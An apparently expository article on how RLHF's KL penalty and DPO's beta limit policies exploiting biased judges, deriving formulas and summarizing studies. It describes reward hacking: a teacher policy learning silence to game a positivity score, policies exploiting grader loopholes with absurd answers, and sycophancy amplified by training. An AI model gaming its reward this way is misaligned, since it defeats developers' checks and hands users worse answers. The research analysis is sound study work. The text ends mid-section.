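# How the KL penalty in reinforcement learning and DPO's beta limit the exploitation of biased judges

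## What are the KL penalty and DPO's beta?

The KL penalty and DPO's beta are settings that limit how far a language model moves from its starting point while developers train it on judgments about which responses are better. The KL penalty is used in online reinforcement learning, where the model writes responses during training, a second model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring responses more likely. The penalty lowers the score in proportion to how far the model has moved. Beta is used in direct preference optimization (DPO), a 2023 method that trains directly on a fixed set of compared responses, with no separate scoring model. Developers need such a limit because the scores and comparisons contain errors, and a model that follows them too far learns to get higher scores without giving better answers.

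The model being trained is called the policy, a probability distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over responses $y$ to a prompt $x$. The reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed model that the policy should stay close to, usually the one training starts from. The judge supplies the training signal. It can be a reward model, which is a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number, or a general-purpose language model instructed to pick the better of two responses.

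Judges have biases, such as a preference for lists. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, illustrate this one with two responses to a question about the benefits of exercise. Both name better heart health, stronger bones and improved mood, one in a sentence and the other in a numbered list. To measure the bias, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, took 200 responses that contained lists, removed the list formatting, and had several judges compare the two versions. An unbiased judge would pick the list version about half the time. GPT-4 Turbo picked it 75.75% of the time, and one open preference model picked it 93.5% of the time.

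Readers want some of this formatting, but language-model judges can favor it more than people do. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that reward models agreed with human majorities more often about list formatting than about any other feature tested, disagreeing in only about 15% of cases. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) showed two people 30 pairs of responses with the same content in markdown and in plain prose. They chose the markdown 57% of the time on average, while four of five language-model judges chose it between 73% and 97% of the time. These gaps are large, though 30 pairs is a small sample. A judge-favored feature is a property that raises the judge's score without making the response better, and a policy can often acquire one more easily than it can acquire knowledge.

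### From choices to scores

Preference data consist of choices between two responses, while reinforcement learning needs a number for each response. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that every response has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$ and that the chance of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

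Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A response whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance, and one whose reward is higher by 3 has a 95% chance. Adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change these chances, and DPO relies on this. To train a reward model, developers search for the reward function that makes the recorded choices most probable.

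The formula also converts a bias into units of reward. Suppose a reward model learned from GPT-4 Turbo's choices and reproduced its 75.75% rate of choosing the list version on every pair that differs only in the list. The reward model would then give the list version a bonus of $\ln(0.7575/0.2425)$, or about 1.14.

### KL divergence and the online objective

KL divergence (short for Kullback-Leibler) measures how far the policy has moved:

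$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

The KL divergence is the average, over responses drawn from the policy, of the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability for a response and the reference policy's. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and it is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. At a divergence of 5 nats, the policy gives its own responses about 150 times the probability that the reference policy gives them, in geometric mean. The log-ratio of a whole response is the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens, the word fragments that a model writes one at a time, so small shifts per token add up over a long answer.

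The average is over the policy's own responses. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) stress in *The Importance of Online Data* that measuring this quantity, or training against it directly, therefore requires fresh samples from the policy as it changes.

Without any penalty, the best policy for a given judge is a degenerate one. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that maximizing expected reward alone puts all the probability on the single highest-scoring response, even if the judge is perfect. The standard objective therefore subtracts a multiple of the divergence:

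$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Here $\lambda$ is the penalty coefficient, which sets how much extra reward justifies a given departure from the reference policy. Most papers write it as $\beta$, but this section uses $\lambda$ to distinguish it from DPO's beta until the algebra connects them. During training, the software subtracts $\lambda \ln(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ from the judge's score for each sampled response and passes the result to a reinforcement learning algorithm, most often proximal policy optimization (PPO).

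The objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}.$$

The proof takes a few lines. For one prompt, the objective is the policy's average of $r - \lambda \ln(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Dividing by $-\lambda$ turns the task into minimizing the average of $\ln(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}) - r/\lambda$. Since $r/\lambda$ equals $\ln e^{r/\lambda}$, the two terms merge into $\ln\big[\pi / (\pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{r/\lambda})\big]$. The denominator does not sum to one over all responses, so divide it by $Z(x)$, which makes it $\pi^*$, and correct for the division outside. What remains to minimize is

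$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \ln Z(x).$$

The second term does not depend on the policy, and the first reaches its minimum of zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$. Korbak and colleagues interpret the result as Bayesian updating, with the reference policy as the prior and $e^{r/\lambda}$ as the evidence. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats the proof for an agent's whole trajectory instead of a single response.

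For judge bias, the most useful form of the solution is the one that Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, use, which compares two responses and so gets rid of $Z(x)$:

$$\ln \frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)} = \ln \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)} + \frac{r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)}{\lambda}.$$

A reference policy might give the same answer as a list one time in five and as prose otherwise. The judge adds its bonus of 1.14 to the list's score. With $\lambda = 1$, the odds of a list rise from 0.25 to about 0.78, so lists make up 44% of the answers. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the odds grow by a factor of nearly 90,000, and almost none of the answers are prose.

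The formula does not depend on where the reward came from. A bonus of 1.14 shifts the odds by the same factor whether it is for a list or for a correct fact. The penalty adds only a dependence on the reference policy. A response that this policy rarely writes needs more reward to become common, and a response to which it gives zero probability stays at zero.

### How DPO's loss follows

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) rearranges this solution to express the reward in terms of the policy. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides the derivation into two parts. The first derives the formula for $\pi^*$ above, the best policy for a given reward. The second shows how to reach that policy from comparisons alone.

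Write $\beta$ for the coefficient from here on. Taking logarithms of the formula for $\pi^*$ and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \ln Z(x).$$

So any reward function can be expressed through the policy that is optimal for it. On its own this is not much use, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response to the prompt and nobody can afford to compute it. But the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and $\beta \ln Z(x)$ is the same in both. Substituting the expression for $r$ into the model makes that term cancel:

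$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\left(\beta \ln \frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)} - \beta \ln \frac{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)}\right).$$

The right-hand side contains only probabilities that language models can compute. The last step puts the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, in the place of the unknown $\pi^*$ and asks for the parameters that make the recorded choices most probable. Write $y_w$ for the preferred response in each pair, $y_l$ for the other, and $h_\theta(y) = \ln \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ for the log-ratio of a response. The loss is then

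$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{(x, y_w, y_l)}\Big[\ln \sigma\big(\beta\, h_\theta(y_w) - \beta\, h_\theta(y_l)\big)\Big].$$

This is the loss for training a reward model, with $\beta\, h_\theta(y)$ in place of the reward. Beta was the weight on the KL term in the original objective, and here it multiplies log-ratios inside a logistic function. The DPO loss has no KL term, and computing it requires no samples from the policy.

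The list example shows what beta does in DPO's loss. If the data contain many labels for one pair, and the judge chose the list in 75.75% of them, the loss is lowest when the expression inside $\sigma$ equals 1.14. With $\beta = 1$, the log-ratios of the two responses must then differ by 1.14 nats. With $\beta = 0.1$, they must differ by 11.4 nats, so the policy has to move ten times as far on the log scale to express the same preference. Rafailov and colleagues used $\beta = 0.1$ by default and 0.5 for summarizing Reddit posts.

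### Why people took the two numbers to be the same

In the list example, DPO with a beta of 0.1 and online training with a penalty coefficient of 0.1 shift the odds by the same amount. This holds in general under ideal conditions. Suppose the judge's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, the supply of labels is unlimited, and every possible response appears in the comparisons. A reward model then recovers the judge's reward exactly, up to a constant for each prompt, and online training that optimizes perfectly arrives at $\pi^*$. The DPO loss is lowest when the policy's implied preference probabilities match the judge's true probabilities on every pair. The log-ratio gap between any two responses must then equal their reward difference divided by $\beta$, and since probabilities sum to one, only $\pi^*$ meets this condition.

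Rafailov and colleagues described DPO as optimizing the same objective as existing methods, with beta as the strength of the KL constraint. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that a perfect minimizer of the DPO loss and a perfect maximizer of the PPO objective satisfy the same formula if the data contain the true preference rates. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) reports a similar result from Azar and colleagues, which also requires the Bradley-Terry model to hold. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) show that the two methods have the same optima even with finite data, if the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of reward functions and optimization is exact.

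Yang and colleagues dispute the equivalence. They observe, as the log-odds formula implies, that if the reference policy favors the worse response strongly enough, $\pi^*$ favors it too, because the reward difference divided by $\beta$ is too small to reverse that preference. They conclude that DPO and online training then pursue different objectives, which seems to go too far for the ideal case. With unlimited Bradley-Terry labels, the DPO loss has its minimum at the log-odds of $\pi^*$, whether those are positive or negative, and they grant that online training also ends up preferring the worse response. Their result is better read as a warning that the shared optimum can be a bad policy.

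The equivalence is also limited because both methods recover the judge's reward, including its bonus for lists. Even a perfect match between the two settings therefore doesn't show whether either one keeps the bias out.

Practice also gives some reason to doubt the equivalence. Swamy and colleagues note that developers of the most capable models had almost always chosen online methods, though they are more laborious, and that published comparisons tended to favor them. Song and colleagues prove that DPO can lose its guarantee when the data cover the possible responses poorly. The equivalence therefore needs testing under real conditions, where a judge has biases and the comparisons cover only a small fraction of what a model could write. If it doesn't hold there, beta and the penalty coefficient may restrain quite different things even when set to the same value.

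### Overoptimization

Both settings are meant to prevent overoptimization, the stage of training at which the judge's score keeps rising while the true quality of the responses falls. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) calls it an extreme form of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Detecting overoptimization requires a second, better score to compare with the judge's. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human raters with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose score, the gold reward, they defined as the true quality. This gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels, and then optimized policies against the smaller models' scores, the proxy rewards. As the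 policy's KL divergence from its starting point grew, the gold reward first rose and then fell.

DPO doesn't train a separate reward model, so it has no proxy score to plot. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tracks how often GPT-4 prefers the policy's responses to those in the dataset and treats that win rate as the gold reward.

The common explanation for the fall is drift. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, and Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, both describe a policy that moves away from the responses in the judge's training data and toward responses that the judge scores unreliably. Limiting divergence is a natural defense against that. A bias toward lists is a different kind of error, because lists are common throughout the data and a policy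 can write more of them while still producing familiar kinds of responses.

The gold scores can also miss this sort of error. In the experiment by Gao and colleagues, the gold model wrote the labels, so any bias it had toward lists would have passed into the proxies and counted as quality. GPT-4 is not a neutral judge either, given its bias toward lists, and Rafailov and colleagues found that with a simple prompt it preferred longer and more repetitive summaries than people did. A policy may therefore be exploiting its judge even when its gold score is rising, though a falling gold score is good evidence of exploitation.

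## How much divergence does it cost to adopt a feature the judge favors?

When a policy starts to put a list in every answer, its KL divergence rises by an amount that depends on how often the reference policy wrote lists. Suppose the reference policy did so in a fraction $p$ of its responses. The cheapest way to write a list every time is to keep those list responses in their original proportions and give up all the others. Each list response then becomes $1/p$ times as probable as before, so its log-ratio is $\ln(1/p)$. Every response that the policy still writes has this log-ratio, so the average is the same:

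$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \ln\frac{1}{p}.$$

Dymetman (2026) proves in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that no policy can show the feature every time with a divergence below $\ln(1/p)$. The divergence of any policy that always shows it equals $\ln(1/p)$ plus that policy's divergence from the filtered reference policy just described, and this second term cannot be negative.

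Adopting a feature that appears in 5% of the reference policy's responses therefore takes 3.0 nats of divergence, and adopting one that appears in half of them takes 0.7. Adopting a correct answer that the reference policy produces once in a million attempts takes 13.8 nats. The divergence depends only on $p$, so a common bad habit takes less of it than a rare good answer.

The KL penalty still helps against exploits that the reference policy would rarely produce. Suppose a judge gave its top score to one particular string of 100 random tokens, each with a probability of one in a thousand under the reference policy. Producing that string every time would mean a divergence of 691 nats, which few rewards could justify. Lists, compliments and a confident tone are common in the text that language models learn from, so adopting them requires much less divergence.

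A policy can also adopt a feature part of the time. The lowest divergence at which it can show the feature in a fraction $\mu$ of its responses is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\mu) = \mu \ln\frac{\mu}{p} + (1-\mu)\ln\frac{1-\mu}{1-p}.$$

The required divergence rises slowly at first. Going from 5% to 50% takes 0.83 nats, and going from 50% to 100% takes another 2.2. A companion paper, *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (Dymetman, 2026), shows that the optimum $\pi^*$ always has the lowest divergence possible for its average reward. So if the reward is only a bonus for the feature, the optimum lies exactly on this curve.

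### A judge with a 60% preference

How far along the curve the policy moves depends on the judge's bias and on $\beta$. Consider a judge that prefers the response with the feature in 60% of pairs that are otherwise equal. This is a mild bias next to the 75.75% that Zhang and colleagues measured for GPT-4 Turbo and lists. The Bradley-Terry formula converts it into a bonus of $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or 0.405. At the optimum that DPO and online training share, the odds of the feature are then

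$$\frac{\mu}{1-\mu} = \frac{p}{1-p}\left(\frac{0.6}{0.4}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

For a feature that starts at 5%, the formula gives these results:

| $\beta$ | Factor on the odds | Responses with the feature | Cost in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 7% | 0.005 |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 11% | 0.03 |
| 0.1 | 58 | 75% | 1.7 |
| 0.05 | 3,325 | 99% | 2.9 |

With beta at 0.1, the default that Rafailov and colleagues used for DPO, a mild bias makes an occasional feature appear in most responses. Raising its frequency from 5% to 75% of responses increases the average score by 0.28 and the penalty by 0.17, a net gain under the objective. Adding it to the remaining quarter would increase the score by another 0.10 but the penalty by another 0.13, so the optimum is below 100%.

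How much a given $\beta$ limits a feature depends as much on the feature's starting frequency as on the judge's bias. With the same judge and $\beta = 0.1$, a feature that starts at 20% ends at 94%, while one that starts at 0.1% ends at only 5%. Dymetman makes a similar comparison for a reward that is 1 when a response passes a check and 0 when it fails. For 90% of responses to pass, $\beta$ must be 0.23 if the reference policy passes 10% of the time, and 0.45 if it passes half the time.

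At $\beta = 0.1$, a feature that starts in 5% of responses reaches half of them if the judge prefers it in 57% of otherwise equal pairs. The good answer that starts at one in a million reaches half only if the judge prefers it in 80% of such pairs. Training may therefore still produce mostly lists even when the judge's preference for good answers is clearly stronger than its preference for lists.

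Small divergences also add up. If a judge has five biases of this size, each toward a feature that occurs independently in 5% of responses, the optimal policy at $\beta = 0.1$ shows each feature in 75% of responses, for a total divergence of 8.5 nats. From that total alone, a developer can't tell whether the policy has picked up five mannerisms or has moved more than halfway, on the log scale, toward an answer it almost never found before.

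These figures are for an ideal policy, and a real one may diverge more because it loses variety during training. Dymetman built a toy example with sequences of three symbols, in which a sequence earned a reward if its first and last symbols matched. The reference policy wrote such sequences about 35% of the time, so always writing them should have required a divergence of about 1.05 nats. But the trained policy could look back only one symbol, so it couldn't compare the last symbol with the first. At $\beta = 0.1$ it put 97% of its probability on a single sequence, three zeros, although nine sequences earned the reward. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* traces part of the problem to the objective. With weak regularization, the target distribution tends to be concentrated already, so a better optimizer would not restore the lost variety. A policy trained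 with a judge that favors lists may end up writing one narrow kind of list.

### When the feature is tied to other qualities

The 60% example assumes that, apart from the bonus, the reference policy's responses with lists have the same distribution of scores as its responses without lists. That is rarely quite true. Lists may go with more complete answers, or with shallower reasoning.

A result by Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, covers the general case. In the notation used here, it implies that the optimum multiplies the odds of a feature by

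$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[e^{r/\beta} \mid \text{feature}\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[e^{r/\beta} \mid \text{no feature}\big]},$$

where both averages are over the reference policy's responses. If the feature only adds a fixed bonus to otherwise identical scores, everything else cancels and the ratio is $e^{0.405/\beta}$, as in the example. If lists go with content that the judge likes, the ratio is larger. If they go with content that it marks down by more than the bonus, lists become rarer, although the judge still prefers a list whenever two responses are otherwise equal.

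The exponential gives high scores extra weight, especially when $\beta$ is small. Shapira and colleagues point out that a few responses with very high scores can therefore reverse the direction of the change, so that a feature spreads despite a lower average score. This danger is greatest when the judge's errors have heavy tails.

They also measured how often real judges favor one such feature, sycophancy, which they define as agreement with a user's false belief. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them all with public reward models. The responses that agreed scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. They then had a model write several responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score, which favors high-scoring responses much as training does. As the number of responses per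 prompt increased, the one they kept agreed with the user more often on prompts where the judge favored agreement and less often on the others.

So a judge's bias can change sign from one prompt to the next, and an average bonus can hide that. The measured share is approximate because the researchers instructed a model to agree or to correct, and an uninstructed reference policy might write different responses of each kind. But the test of direction is good evidence that the gap in scores, not just the presence of the feature, determines which way optimization moves the policy.

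The formula also gives the correction that would exactly cancel the drift. A developer would subtract $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio above from the score of every response with the feature. In the 60% example, this amount is the bonus of 0.405. The correction requires a detector for the feature, and Shapira and colleagues warn that a policy trained against a detector may learn to exploit the detector's errors too.

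### Habits that start early

Adopting a feature doesn't necessarily take more divergence in a long response, even though divergence adds up over tokens. At each token, the policy's next-token probabilities are compared with the reference policy's, given the same preceding text, including what the policy has already written. Once an answer opens with a bullet point, the reference policy also makes a second one likely, so the second may add little divergence.

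For a policy that always writes lists, most of the 3.0 nats of divergence therefore occurs at the token that opens the list. The total is about the same for an answer of 50 tokens and one of 1,000, but the average per token falls from 0.06 to 0.003 nats. A developer who watches only that average could see a small number even though every answer contains a list.

A feature incurs a larger KL penalty if the reference policy would not continue it on its own. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026), which proposes a way to train reasoning without labeled answers, includes a lemma showing that if a policy differs from its reference by at least a fixed amount at a constant fraction of positions, the total penalty grows at least in proportion to the length of the response. The penalty would grow this way for a policy that flattered the user in every paragraph if the reference policy was unlikely to do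 so each time. The paper uses the lemma to argue that the penalty discourages a model from abandoning real reasoning to make its answers agree. That argument assumes that abandoning reasoning requires repeated departures from the reference policy. The lemma doesn't cover a single early switch into a pattern that the reference policy then continues.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues produced a switch of this kind in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (2024). Their policy played a teacher in a written conversation. The base version of Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model, wrote the student's lines and also served as the reference policy. A small classifier scored each student reply from 0 to 1 for how positive it sounded, and this score was the policy's reward. An episode ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens.

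The researchers first tried a fixed KL penalty on each token. Once the policy found a strategy with a high reward, the penalty no longer restrained it, and a penalty large enough to restrain it also kept it from learning anything. They then designed a network that keeps the total divergence of an episode within a budget of 10 or 20 nats.

With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher policy learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned 0.5, and empty turns use so few tokens that many of them fit into one episode. The policy used a large part of its budget on the first few replies. After several rounds of silence, Mixtral gave more silence a high probability, so continuing added almost no divergence. The policy also changed from double to single spacing to make room for more turns, which added divergence more or less only once. A budget of 10 nats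 was too small for all of this, but the policy still used nearly all of it to move toward silence, and partly succeeded.

The teaching got worse. The researchers had GPT-3.5-turbo compare transcripts from the trained policies and from the base model:

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model against the 20-nat policy | Base model, 88.7% | Base model, 96.0% |
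| Base model against the 10-nat policy | Base model, 84.7% | Base model, 71.0% |
| 10-nat against 20-nat policy | 10-nat policy, 82.3% | 10-nat policy, 85.7% |

GPT-3.5-turbo is itself a language-model judge with its own biases, but a judge doesn't need to be subtle to rate a silent teacher below one that talks.

Cohen and colleagues also tested whether total divergence or divergence per token was the better guide to behavior. They continued the training with episodes of 512 tokens and kept the total budget the same, which halved the divergence available per token. If divergence per token mattered more, the longer conversations should have looked more normal. Instead, empty replies stayed about as frequent with the 10-nat budget and became more frequent with the 20-nat budget, because more of each conversation came after the switch. They advise developers to think in terms of total divergence.

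### What an imitator leaves possible

Cohen and colleagues trace the problem to the reference policy, which only imitates people. An imitator trained on limited data must give some probability to acts that the people it imitates would never perform, because the data can't rule them out. Suppose a trusted person never does something, but the imitator gives it a probability of 1%. A policy that always does it has a KL divergence of only 4.6 nats from the imitator, but an infinite divergence from the person. Training on someone's behavior therefore teaches an imitator what that person does much more reliably than what the person avoids.

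The silent teacher may be an example of this. A limit of 10 nats allows a policy to always do something that the reference policy does about once in 22,000 times. The researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 conversations in Mixtral's training data has a teacher who keeps saying nothing. If they are right, the policy was within 10 nats of the reference model but more than 10 nats from the distribution of its training data. Their guess is plausible, but nobody counted the conversations.

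Their main theorem makes the argument for an ideal imitator, known as Solomonoff induction. This imitator considers every hypothesis about human behavior that a computer program can express, and gives a program of $\ell$ bits a starting weight of $2^{-\ell}$, so simple hypotheses get more weight. It then updates the weights on the behavior it observes. The theorem concerns the moment when some event $E$ happens for the first time. From then on, there is a policy that earns close to the highest possible reward and whose divergence from the imitator, measured in bits, is less than

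$$\Delta = K(U) + K(E) + K(c) + d.$$

Here $K$ is the length of the shortest program that computes something, $U$ is the reward function, and $d$ is a small constant. The number $c$ encodes the policy's target reward, given the probability of the history so far. One bit is 0.69 nats.

The proof constructs a double for every hypothesis. The double behaves exactly like the original until $E$ happens, then maximizes reward. Its program adds to the original a test for $E$, the reward function, and a procedure that searches for a policy good enough to reach the target. These additions take at most $\Delta$ bits, so the double starts with at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the weight of the original. Since $E$ has never happened before, the two have made identical predictions about all the data so far, and the ratio of their weights has not changed. When $E$ happens, at least a fraction $2^{-\Delta}$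 of the imitator's total weight therefore lies on hypotheses that predict reward maximization. A policy that maximizes reward from that point has a KL divergence from the imitator of at most $\ln(1/p)$ with $p = 2^{-\Delta}$, the same as a policy that always does what the imitator would do with probability $p$. If $\Delta$ were 20 bits, this bound would be 13.9 nats, no matter how long the policy continued to maximize reward.

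More training data doesn't help much either. It can only make events that have not happened before harder to find, and Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. A policy can imitate the reference without adding any KL divergence until such an event occurs, and then use its whole KL budget at once.

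How much this matters in practice depends on $\Delta$, which nobody has measured for a real model. If the extra program took 1,000 bits, the bound would be 693 nats, and the theorem would not show that a budget of 20 nats is unsafe. The theorem also proves only that a dangerous policy exists within the limit, not that training would find it. No computer can run Solomonoff induction, and Mixtral only loosely resembles it. The researchers acknowledge that their experiment doesn't test one step of the argument, the claim that policies with nearly maximal reward are simple because they are optimal, since silence is simple for other reasons. The experiment also covers only one task and six training runs, after they discarded a seventh that had learned too little. It does clearly show that a small budget can allow a lasting change in a trained policy's behavior, which is the part of the theory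 that matters most for judge-favored features.

Cohen and colleagues show that the problem would be worse under a limit on total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of outcomes. Under that limit, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximize reward, even when the reference policy is a perfect copy of the trusted person. A KL limit at least prevents the new policy from taking actions that have zero probability under the reference policy.

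The proposed remedy is to use a pessimistic imitator as the reference policy. This imitator considers every hypothesis that still has substantial weight after seeing the data, and gives each action the lowest probability it has under any of them. If under one of these hypotheses teachers never go silent, the imitator gives silence a probability of zero, and a policy with a finite KL budget can never choose it. Where the hypotheses disagree, the probabilities add up to less than one, and the imitator asks a human for help with the remaining probability.

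The pessimistic imitator never gives an action more probability than the trusted person it imitates would, as long as the true description of that person is among the hypotheses it keeps. Any policy within 10 nats of the imitator is then also within 10 nats of the person. The probability that the imitator asks for help tends to zero as it learns.

Such a cautious reference has considerable drawbacks. There may be no useful policy close to it, and staying strictly close to human behavior limits how far a model can surpass people. Nobody has a practical way to compute the pessimistic imitator, so the proposal has not been tested in experiments. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of separately trained models might approximate it, but they hesitate to rely on that where a failure would be catastrophic. The proposal would also do little about a bias toward lists, because people do write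 lists and every credible hypothesis would give them a fair probability.

### Which flaw a policy finds first

The reference policy's habits also affect which of a judge's flaws a policy discovers. In online training, a policy can learn to exploit a flaw only after it happens to write a response that triggers it and the judge rewards that response. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, multiplied these two chances and tested whether the product predicts the outcome. They call it a flaw's exposure, the expected number of rewarded responses of that kind in one training step:

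$$\text{exposure} = N \times \text{starting frequency} \times \text{judge error rate},$$

where $N$ is the number of responses per step, 256 in their experiments. The error rate is the share of problems on which the judge accepts the flawed response as correct.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, on mathematics problems, with other language models judging whether its answers matched the correct ones. Such judges sometimes accept absurd answers, such as a lone opening brace or the words "Thought process:" with nothing after them. The policy rarely wrote any of the 14 kinds studied on its own. They made up 19 of 174,760 responses, too few for exploitation to start within the planned 300 steps. The researchers therefore first fine-tuned the policy on a set of its own correct answers, with some replaced by absurd ones. Each kind made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the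 set, and the researchers rotated these shares among the kinds so that an answer's frequency varied separately from how often the judges wrongly accepted it.

Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 36 main runs, which used seven judges. In all 12, the policy first exploited the flaw with the highest exposure. That flaw had the highest error rate in only 6 of these runs and was the most frequent in only 2. In 5 runs it was neither, and only exposure, the product of error rate and frequency, identified it. Exposure also predicted when exploitation began. When exposure was twice as high, exploitation started after about half as many steps.

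These 12 runs are not fully independent, because they started from only three fine-tuned models. Six further runs give stronger evidence. Each started from its own model, with only two kinds of absurd answer added, and Lyu and colleagues recorded their predictions before training. In one pairing, on 90% of problems a judge accepted an unsupported claim that the answer was correct, and on 61% it accepted an appeal to the writer's own advanced methods. The policy initially wrote the appeal several times as often as the claim, and it exploited the appeal first. In all six runs, exposure correctly predicted which flaw the policy would exploit first.

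Starting frequency gave a flaw an early lead but didn't predict which flaw would be more common by the end of training. In three of the four runs where the judge had a lower error rate on the flaw that spread first, the other flaw had replaced it by the end. Once most responses in a batch contain the same exploit, it no longer distinguishes one response from another. Another exploit can then spread if the judge accepts it more often and the policy still produces it occasionally.

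High exposure was not enough by itself either. Every case of exploitation occurred on hard problems, which the original policy solved at most twice in eight attempts. The training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each response with others to the same problem. When honest attempts mostly fail, an absurd answer that is accepted scores well above the rest, and on hard problems it received about 2.6 times the reinforcement it got on easy ones. The results come from a single small policy deliberately seeded with known flaws, so a larger model might find others that nobody has listed.

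Lyu and colleagues used no KL penalty, so we can only infer how one would have changed the outcome. When a flaw is more common at the start, the policy is more likely to find it, and making it a habit takes less divergence, $\ln(1/p)$, where $p$ is its starting frequency. The flaws that a policy finds early therefore tend to be the ones that a KL penalty restrains least. In one of the runs with the two claims of correctness, the starting policy appealed to advanced methods in 2.16% of its responses and made the unsupported claim in 0.39%. Always writing the first would take 3.8 nats of divergence from that policy, and always writing the second would take 5.5. Before the fine-tuning, all 14 kinds of flaw together were so rare that adopting any of them would have taken more than 9 nats.

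## What does the penalty coefficient mean in online RL?

The strength of a penalty coefficient depends on the scale of the reward. The optimal policy depends on the reward only through the ratio $r/\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the penalty coefficient, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving the coefficient. If one judge grades answers from 0 to 100 and another gives the same grades on a scale from 0 to 1, the first needs a coefficient 100 times as large for the same optimal policy.

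Changing the learning rate doesn't correct a reward term that is scaled wrongly relative to the penalty. *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that multiplying the reward part of the update by a factor $\alpha$ divides the penalty's effective strength by $\alpha$. In simulated training with $\alpha$ above 1, the objective with the intended penalty peaked at around step 70 and then fell, because the policy moved further than that penalty justified. With $\alpha$ below 1, training levelled off at a much lower reward.

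In DPO, the labels fix the scale of the reward. A judge that prefers lists in 60% of otherwise equal pairs always gives lists a bonus of 0.405. A reward model trained on the same choices starts out on this scale too, but developers can rescale its scores before reinforcement learning. If they divide the scores by 3, an online coefficient of 0.1 restrains the policy as much as a beta of 0.3 would in ideal DPO. A feature that starts in 5% of responses then ends up in 17% of them instead of 75%. Other judges were never on this scale. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) used a language model that graded answers from 1 to 5, and one of its points doesn't correspond to any particular rate of preference.

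### Fixed coefficients, targets and budgets

Developers can keep the coefficient fixed or let the software adjust it. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) notes that developers often adjust it to keep the KL divergence near a target, a method from Ziegler and colleagues. The software raises the coefficient when the divergence is above the target and lowers it when it is below.

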